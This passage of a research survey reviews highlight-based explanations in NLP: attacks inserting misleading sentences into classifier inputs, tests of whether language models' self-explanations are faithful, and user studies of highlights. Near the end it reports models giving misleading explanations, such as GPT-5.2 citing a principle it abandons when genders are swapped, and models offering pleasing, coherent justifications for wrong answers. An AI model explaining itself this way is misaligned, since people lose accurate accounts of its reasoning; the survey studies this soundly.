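| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
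| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the select-predict models lose less under attack on four of the five datasets. These models look less strong when compared by their scores after the attack. They are far ahead on the beer reviews, and the information bottleneck is ahead on FEVER, but all three models are within a point of one another on MultiRC, and the full-text model is still the best on SQuAD.

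The reversal on hotel reviews comes from the choice of words. When the inserted sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", the information bottleneck's selector marked the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". In the beer reviews, it marked "horrible" or "fabulous" in the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The selector for hotels seems to mark words about cleanliness regardless of what they describe. Position also mattered on SQuAD, where the same model's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 with the misleading sentence at the end and to 40.9 with it at the beginning.

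Training the selector on human highlights made it more vulnerable to misleading sentences. On MultiRC, it raised agreement with the reference sentences from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised how often the selector marked the misleading sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.8 to 5.0 points. A selector that imitates annotators apparently learns to pick sentences that look relevant, including misleading ones.

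Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for marking them. With this training, the information bottleneck's accuracy under attack on FEVER rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, and the share of cases in which it marked the reference evidence and avoided the misleading sentence rose from 31.8% to 65.4%. Encouragingly, training with sentences unrelated to the claims also helped against sentences written to mislead.

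Added text can also change a highlight while the prediction stays the same. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes a search for combinations of trigger words that do this. Under attack, the models tended to degenerate or select spurious cues, and those built on BERT were generally affected most. Adversarial training on the movie reviews and MultiRC, meant to make predictions more robust, did not significantly stabilize the highlights.

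## Language models asked to name the words they used

A user can get a highlight from a language model by asking for one. For example, the user gives the model the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", asks whether it is positive or negative, and then asks for the most important words. The model might answer "positive" and then "superb". This takes one extra request and requires no access to the model's internal values. Some models add highlights unprompted. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) includes a reply in which ChatGPT calls a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film positive and quotes "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" as signs of admiration, although "Middle-earth" is only the name of the story's setting.

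When researchers ask a language model which words it used to choose a label, they call its answer a self-explanation. They can ask for it before or after the label, and as either a short list or a score for every word. They can also ask for a copy of the text with the important words blanked out, which shows exactly where those words are.

These formats lack the guarantees of the selecting models. Listing the words before the label resembles a select-predict model, but the whole review is still in the input when the model generates the label, so an unlisted word can change the answer. Listing them after the label resembles predict-select-verify without the verification. In both cases the highlight is a report that the model generates, and "superb" may appear in it only because people usually give words like "superb" as reasons.

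A model's list of the words it used could be accurate. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same weights produce the label and the explanation, so a model could in principle draw on its own classification behavior when it explains. They add that it may not need to, because a model that imitates people closely enough in both tasks would give explanations that fit its labels.

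### ChatGPT on a hundred sentences

Huang's team tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they prompted it to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and computed the deletion scores from that. They compared ChatGPT's word scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in confidence.

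| | Words first: comprehensiveness | Words first: sufficiency | Label first: comprehensiveness | Label first: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well on the tests as LIME's, which needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the tests were not sensitive enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. Removing the word ChatGPT scored highest changed the label for only 16% of sentences when it gave the scores before the label, and 7% when it gave the label first. The scores were also coarse. When ChatGPT gave them first, it used an average of only 2.72 different values per sentence, although sentences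 averaged 18.2 words.

Short lists, which are closer to what users normally see, did worse than LIME's top words on one measure, comprehensiveness. They scored 0.10 when the words came before the label and 0.11 when the label came first, while LIME's top words scored 0.17 and 0.18.

Asking for an explanation also seemed to make ChatGPT less accurate. It labeled 92 sentences correctly when it only had to classify, 88 when it scored the words afterwards, and 85 when it scored them first. When the label came first, the scores can't have influenced it, because the model had not generated them yet. The longer instructions may have influenced it, though a difference of four sentences could also be chance.

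*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar gap for three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The extracts they chose correlated well with human judgment but did not always describe the model's decision fully and accurately.

### Remove the words and ask again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy wanted a check that needs no confidence scores. For sentiment, it works as follows:

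1. The model classifies the review as "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The prompt mentions that some words may be redacted.
2. The model lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. A program replaces the listed words in the review with the marker REDACTED.
4. In a new session, the model classifies the redacted review with the same prompt as before.

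In this test, a marker replaces the highlighted words, and the model is asked to classify the review again in a new session. The highlight passes if the model can no longer classify the review. The session has to be new because the old one still contains the original review and the first answer. The marker keeps the sentence grammatical, which is meant to reduce the problem that deleting words produces out-of-distribution input.

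Suppose a model labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive and lists only "superb". The redacted review is "The plot is thin but the acting is REDACTED". If the model now answers "unknown", the highlight passes. But it could easily answer "positive" again, because "but" after a complaint suggests that praise is coming. The highlight would then be counted as unfaithful, even if "superb" was the most influential word in the original. The failure shows that the list was incomplete, since the prompt asked for every word needed to determine the sentiment, but not that "superb" had no influence.

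If the model lists "but" as well, the remaining text is "The plot is thin REDACTED the acting is REDACTED", and the new answer may be "negative". The label has changed, but the model can still classify the text. Some later studies count any change of label as a pass, so the same highlight can pass one version of the check and fail another. A list of all nine words would presumably pass both, though Madsen and colleagues did not see models redact whole texts.

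They ran the check on Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), using only texts that the model had classified correctly. Llama 2 70B's word lists were faithful on RTE, where the model decides whether one text implies another, and on bAbI-1, whose simple questions depend on two words, a person and a place. Its lists were not faithful on IMDB reviews, where the much smaller Mistral did far better than every other model. When the models themselves blanked out the words, Falcon 40B did best on IMDB. Because the results were so uneven, a good score on one task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

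Rewording the prompts, or asking what "a human" rather than "you" would answer, made little difference for Llama 2 70B. This is what we would expect if the model lists words that people generally find important, but it doesn't prove that it does.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that checks of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. This seems right, since the check compares two answers and not the processes that produced them. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know which words the answer depends on.

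### Training on words that were influential

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested whether models can learn to name influential words better in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned Llama 2, with tweets labeled for sentiment (Sentiment140), sentence pairs (SNLI) and news topics (AGNews).

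Nobody can supply true explanations for the model to learn from, so they built likely ones from an attribution score. For each word w in a text x with predicted label ŷ, they computed

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x<sub>−w</sub>)

where x<sub>−w</sub> is the text with w redacted. The word with the largest value became the training answer. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", that word is "hate". They made three kinds of training example from it: the word itself, the tweet with "hate" redacted, and a counterfactual, "I love waking up early", in which another word pushes the prediction toward the second most likely label.

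The researchers trained each model on 50,000 of these examples, plus 10,000 from its original instruction data to preserve its other skills. They tested each model on about 5,000 new texts per dataset and counted an explanation as faithful if the model gave the edited text a different label in a new session. They left out explanations that broke the format or changed more than one word. The table gives the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

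| | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word, 7B | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| Listed word, 13B | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redacted text, 7B | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| Redacted text, 13B | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
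| Counterfactual, 13B | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

The score rose in 15 of the 18 cases and fell in 3, so the abstract's claim of improvement across all tasks and styles is a little too strong. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually changed the scores little or lowered them.

A score of 0.300 may be near the maximum for a single word, even though it looks low. When Doi and colleagues ran the check on 1,000 of their own Sentiment140 training examples, redacting the most influential word changed the label for only 34.2% of tweets with the 7B model and 30.4% with the 13B model. With two labels, if redacting the most influential word doesn't change the answer, redacting any other single word probably won't either. Most of these tweets evidently contain enough other cues to keep their label, as the review in the running example might without "superb".

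The gains should also be discounted somewhat, because the training answers come from redacting words and watching the output, which is nearly what the test does. The model is therefore learning to predict the test's result, which is still useful because a single answer replaces one run per word. A more serious problem is that, after training on listed words, classification accuracy on AGNews fell from 0.750 to 0.532 for the 7B model and from 0.815 to 0.597 for the 13B model, although Doi and colleagues write that accuracy did not drop significantly. A less reliable classifier may change its answer more easily when a word is removed, whatever the quality of its explanations. The improvement on Sentiment140 is more convincing because accuracy rose there.

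Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. When the prompt allowed any number of words on Sentiment140, training raised the score for word lists from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. Longer lists pass more easily, but the trained models also did better when the researchers compared lists of equal length. This was not consistently true of redacted texts or counterfactuals. Training the 13B model to list words for tweets raised its score by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews, and also helped with the two other formats on tweets.

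The researchers think the models had not merely learned a trick that suits the test, because the same model named words such as "hate" and "not" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This is weak evidence, since a fixed rule, such as naming the word most typical of the label, would also give different words for different topics.

### Editing the text until the label changes

When a model rewrites a text as a counterfactual, the words it changes can serve as a highlight. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared those words with the ones people marked in the ERASER test sets for movie reviews and e-SNLI, the latter reduced to a yes-or-no question about whether one sentence implies another. The study tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion.

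Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change the label, and then classified the edited version. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the label. To measure agreement with people, the researchers counted how many of the individual edits fell inside human highlights:

ESMP = TP / (TP + FP)

Evidence-supported modification precision is the fraction of a model's edits that fall inside the highlights, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of edits inside and FP the number outside. For example, a model might change the running review from "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" to "The plot is thin and the acting is dreadful". If an annotator highlighted "acting is superb", one of the two edits is inside the highlight, so the score is 0.5.

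The models received three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt stated the predicted label and asked for a minimal edit. The second kept the classification and the edit in one conversation. The third, a rationale-guided prompt, first asked for the words that caused the label and then allowed the model to change only those words. The table shows some of the results on movie reviews.

| | Flip rate: plain | Flip rate: one conversation | Flip rate: rationale-guided | ESMP: plain | ESMP: rationale-guided |
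|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.333 | 0.295 |
| Llama 8B | 0.799 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.359 | 0.462 |
| Llama 70B | 0.824 | 0.960 | 0.894 | 0.439 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.285 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.331 | 0.413 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.940 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.543 | 0.598 |

Larger models were much better at changing their own predictions. Averaged over the three prompts, the flip rate on movie reviews rose from 0.042 for the smallest Llama model to 0.893 for the largest, and from 0.124 to 0.873 for Qwen. On e-SNLI, it rose from 0.198 to 0.885 for Llama and from 0.514 to 0.936 for Qwen. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points. But for Llama on movie reviews, almost all the gain came below 8 billion parameters.

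Larger models also more often edited words that people had highlighted. On movie reviews, average ESMP rose from 0.334 for the smallest Llama model to 0.500 for the largest, and from 0.298 to 0.585 for Qwen. On e-SNLI, the largest Llama model scored 0.505 and the smallest 0.257, while the largest Qwen model scored 0.498 and the smallest 0.341. By Jain and colleagues' count, human highlights cover 31% of the movie review text, so the smallest models' edits to those reviews agreed with people about as often as random edits would have. Even the largest models made 40 to 50% of their edits outside the human highlights.

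The rationale-guided prompt gave the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 settings (ten models on two datasets) and the smallest edits also in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look more human but less faithful. Their figures only partly support the claim about faithfulness. The prompt's flip rate was lower than the single conversation's in 13 of the 20 settings but lower than the plain prompt's in only 9, and its average was slightly higher than the plain prompt's (0.629 versus 0.618). Only the three largest Qwen models had lower flip rates with the rationale-guided prompt than with either alternative on both datasets. On movie reviews, their flip rates were 7 to 11 points lower than with the plain prompt. For these models, edits that agreed better with human markings were less likely to change the answer.

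A flip is limited evidence, because adding "I hated it" to the end of the running review would probably make the label negative without showing anything about "superb". The instruction to change as little as possible discourages such additions, and ESMP penalizes them if they fall outside the human highlights, but the flip rate alone does not penalize them.

### Whether explanations in free text do better

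The strongest recent case for self-explanations concerns free text, and the models in it are newer than those in the tests on marked words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. Another language model then predicts the answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

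NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 30%.

Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. To see whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, for example, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The difference is evidence of self-knowledge, but any capable model that gave the same answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

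Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process, and that asking for an explanation can change the prediction. Models also tend to give responses that please users, which can result in a coherent justification for a wrong answer. They therefore consider self-explanations highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, and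 recommend also judging them by whether they help people make better decisions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also distrust the existing tests of whether such explanations are faithful. A model can give different answers to the same input, and even a missing comma can change its answer, so a new label after an edit may have little to do with the edited words. A model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Citing several papers, including *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024), they point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment-bearing words are removed. They acknowledge that this could also mean the explanation was unfaithful, since the answer did not depend on the named words.

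These objections apply mainly to the remove-and-ask-again check and to counterfactual edits. Repeating the check several times and comparing the results with those from removing random words would partly answer them. They apply less to Mayne's test, which compares real cases and removes nothing. Mayne's team also measured how much randomness could lower the scores. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The skeptics' paper leaves aside tests based on prediction, so it doesn't really address this evidence.

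A result about free-text explanations of patient records doesn't necessarily hold for lists of words from film reviews. An explanation such as "I relied mainly on the patient's age" helps predict the model's output for another patient, but highlighting "superb" doesn't show what the model would do with "dull".

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation more directly, although their highlights came from an attribution method and not from asking the model. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each pair, GPT-5 mini predicted how a smaller model would answer the second question, with or without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

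| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Free text after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words were useless for this purpose, but a whole sentence helped more than a free-text justification written after the answer. The length and completeness of the evidence seem to matter more here than whether it is a highlight or free text. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but largely by giving information about the passage, since Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by an average of 18.2 points even when GPT-5 mini was predicting the other two models' answers.

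## User studies of what readers do with highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) describe three uses for a highlight, each with different requirements: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding whether to take the model's advice.

Suppose a classifier labels the review in the running example negative and highlights "plot is thin". The reviewer could object that the model ignored the praise for the acting, or that a thin plot isn't enough to make a review negative. The first objection is valid only if the unmarked words had no effect, which even a select-predict model doesn't guarantee. Someone disputing a decision therefore needs a highlight that covers everything that affected the outcome.

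A developer wants to know whether the model relied on the wrong words or misinterpreted the right ones, because the two errors need different repairs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, to a classifier for harmful comments. For some harmless comments that the classifier called toxic, the scores pointed to single words, such as swear words or political terms. A developer could respond by adding harmless comments with those words to the training data, but this would waste effort if the scores were unfaithful. The highlight's plausibility matters much less, since an odd highlight may be the best clue that the model is using a shortcut.

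In the third use of highlights, the reader takes advice from the model without knowing the right answer. Most experiments on decisions test this use. The reader can learn from the highlighted words, or trust the model less if the highlights make no sense. This doesn't require faithful highlights, as the earlier example of content words and punctuation showed, but it does require highlights that look worse when the prediction is wrong.

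### Labeling a text from its highlight alone

Jain and colleagues tested whether people can work out the label from the highlight alone. They took 100 test items from the movie reviews and 100 from MultiRC. Three crowd workers labeled each highlight, and their majority vote counted as the answer. The workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the highlight's readability from 1 to 5.

The highlights came from human annotators, FRESH, Lei and colleagues' model, or random selection. The model and random highlights were either one continuous span or separate words.

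| | Movies: accuracy | Movies: confidence | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, span | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, words | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues, span | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
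| Lei and colleagues, words | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random span | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random words | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

People who saw only FRESH's highlights classified movie reviews with an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for people who saw a random span. Each highlight covers about 30% of the review, so a random span is usually more than 200 tokens long, and most passages of that length contain some opinion. Accuracy was only 0.65 when people saw the same amount of text as random separate words, which break up the phrases. Much of FRESH's success therefore comes from showing people a long, readable passage, and its choice of passage accounts for only eight more correct reviews out of 100.

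On MultiRC, readers gave four more correct answers with FRESH's spans than with random ones, and eight fewer with spans from Lei and colleagues' model. Always answering "false" would be right a little more than half the time. The task is harder because each question needs at least two sentences, which may be far apart, so a single span of about three sentences can easily miss one. A reading passage may also state a fact only once, while a movie review usually repeats its verdict in different words.

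The random spans also show why success in this task is weak evidence of faithfulness. People identified the sentiment of 84 reviews from these spans by understanding the text, even though no model had selected the words. FRESH's classifier does receive only the highlight, but that follows from its design, not from the user study. A person and the classifier could both label the same 200 tokens "positive" while relying on different ones.

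People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On MultiRC, they were slightly more confident with spans from Lei and colleagues' model than with spans from FRESH, although they were right 12 fewer times out of 100. Jain and colleagues expected people to prefer continuous spans, and people did rate them as more readable for every method. But they rated random spans of movie reviews about as readable as human highlights, so the ratings mostly reflect whether the words form normal text.

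### Highlights beside an unreliable model

In practice, people usually see the whole text, with the highlight and prediction added. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tests this kind of help by asking people whether a hotel review is genuine or deceptive, which they find very difficult. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the results of two experiments on deceptive reviews. In one, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people helped by the model 74.6%.

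The help was useful, but people would have done better by copying every one of the model's predictions. When a model is so much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with the model raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize the model's errors.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, avoided this problem by choosing comments on which the model often failed. They first had 54 people judge each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 people, 80 in each of six conditions, then read 48 comments each and guessed what share of the first group had called each comment toxic, choosing from 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%.

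The highlights came from a select-predict model trained to mark every toxic word. They appeared in red, and participants knew that the model was "not entirely reliable". A "partial" version kept only the most useful passage. A "keyword" version marked words that a separate, much simpler classifier associates with toxicity, regardless of context.

The table's two error columns add up to all the wrong answers, so they appear to count guesses that were too low or too high.

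| What people saw besides the comment | Correct | Agreed with model | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
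| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, the model was right only 37.5% of the time. Showing people its prediction made them agree with it about 10 percentage points more often, and adding highlights had almost no further effect on agreement or accuracy. They designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

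Highlights without a prediction changed the kind of mistake people made. Guesses that were too low rose by 7.7 points (p = 0.004), and guesses that were too high fell by 4.6 points (p = 0.034). The model tends to mark nothing when it classifies a comment as harmless. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the marked text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. For a moderator, this would mean fewer unfair removals but more missed abuse.

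The clearest benefit of highlights was speed, as they removed the 1.7 seconds per comment that seeing a prediction added. The keyword version saved about as much time as the full one and gave similar accuracy, even though its marks didn't come from the model whose prediction people saw. For these readers, faithful highlights apparently had no advantage over a list of rude words. But the comparison isn't very sensitive, because the model predicted that about half the comments were harmless, and all three versions would mark little or nothing in those.

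The choice of comments makes this a fair test of whether people can detect the model's errors, but an unusual setting for studying how they use its advice. The model picks the right category for 86% of comments in the full dataset, and people who saw fewer errors might have relied on it differently.

Free-text explanations may work better than highlights for subtly toxic posts. *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment with over 450 participants in which free-text explanations helped moderators detect such posts, and contrasts this with the earlier results for highlights.

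### Highlights compared with confidence scores

A model can also indicate that it may be wrong by reporting a low confidence. Bansal and colleagues therefore asked whether highlights add anything to a confidence score. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, two of which used highlights: judging the sentiment of 50 beer reviews and of 50 Amazon book reviews. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. (The third task, law-school admission questions, used written arguments.)

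The study used reviews chosen so that the model, a RoBERTa classifier, was right 84% of the time, about as often as people. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct. They could earn a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't reach by always following the model.

One group saw only the model's recommendation and confidence. A second also saw the words that LIME scored as most important for the predicted class. A third saw words for both classes in different colors. In the running review, "acting is superb" would be in one color and "plot is thin" in the other. In an adaptive version, the words for the other class appeared only when the model's confidence was low.

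On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% with the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the predicted class were added. That drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). None of the other versions significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone on either set of reviews.

The model's confidence score was already very informative. In each of the two sets of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 where its confidence was higher and on 18 of the 25 where it was lower. A reader who took extra care with the lower-confidence reviews would therefore be checking seven of the eight errors. To add much to this, highlights would have to help readers find the one high-confidence error or correct the other seven.

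Bansal and colleagues also conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their evidence for highlights is mixed. When the model was wrong, marking the words for the predicted class lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Each set had only eight wrong predictions, so a few unusual reviews could also explain the difference.

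Highlighting evidence for both classes seemed to reduce overreliance. The researchers give the example of a review that begins with praise and ends negatively, where a hurried reader may stop after the opening if only that part is marked. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the marks helped them read faster, while about 17% used them to check the model's reasoning. Highlights also saved time in the toxicity experiment, but people missed more of what the model had left unmarked.

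One of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each class by hand, and the adaptive version showed these phrases instead of LIME's words. More people called the hand-picked phrases useful (53% compared with 38% for beer, and 50% compared with 40% for books), but people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of highlights. Choosing the most convincing phrase for the model's answer can also make a wrong answer look right.

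### How readers misjudge colored words

Even a faithful display can fail if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with each word shaded red according to its supposed importance. The importance scores were random. Participants rated how important one word per sentence had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. The 7,500 ratings should have depended only on the shade of red.

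Shade had by far the largest effect on importance ratings, so people mostly understood the display. But other properties, such as word length, also affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect the initial rise occurs because longer words have a larger colored area. If "is" and "superb" had the same shade in the running review, readers would tend to rate "is" as less important.

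People also rated a word higher if it expressed strong sentiment. This suggests that they partly rated how important the word seemed to them, which was not what they were asked. One participant gave a period a rating of only 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". This is a problem for debugging because a model may have learned to treat a period as a sign of a positive review, and the same participant might dismiss a highlight that correctly revealed this.

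Ratings also depended on the surrounding sentence. The same shade received a lower rating when other words were darker, and words in longer sentences generally received lower ratings. Ratings gradually rose over the 150 sentences, so a person's first few judgments aren't directly comparable with later ones.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real attribution scores from a sentiment classifier. Word length affected ratings in all three experiments. Capitalization and a word's position in the sentence had significant effects only in the German experiment, so these effects are less well established. Replacing the colors with bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colors to correct for predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time.

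A follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that the color of one word can change how important people think a neighboring word is. It asked 100 people about words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, showing random scores to 64 people and SHAP scores to the other 36. With random scores, a strongly colored "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a unit. A strongly colored neighbor outside such a unit made a word seem less important by contrast. The pattern differed with SHAP scores, where words to the right had the clearer effect within a unit.

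These neighbor effects were small compared with the effect of a word's own color, and some only just reached statistical significance. The study also reproduced the effect of word length. Neither study tested whether the misjudgments lead to worse decisions. Both used graded colors. A yes-or-no highlight has no shades to compare, but a word's length or readers' own opinion of the word could still influence them.

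### Marking sentences instead of words

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word. Marking whole sentences would avoid some of the difficulties, since readers wouldn't have to judge "New" and "York" separately. The experiment by Hong and Roth described earlier supports this, though it tested GPT-5 mini instead of human readers. Naming the most influential sentence helped the model predict other models' answers, but naming single words did not.

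Naming the top three sentences instead of one increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 percentage points. When the explanation named one sentence and also listed the most influential words within it, the gain fell to 8.6 points. Having a language model rewrite the selected evidence as a fluent explanation reduced the gain to about 2 points.

Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match what people would do. Someone who sees source sentences highlighted beside a language model's answer also has a different task, because they usually want to know whether the answer is right. A sentence that shows why the model answered as it did can help if the reader checks it against the answer, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the highlights did in the beer reviews.
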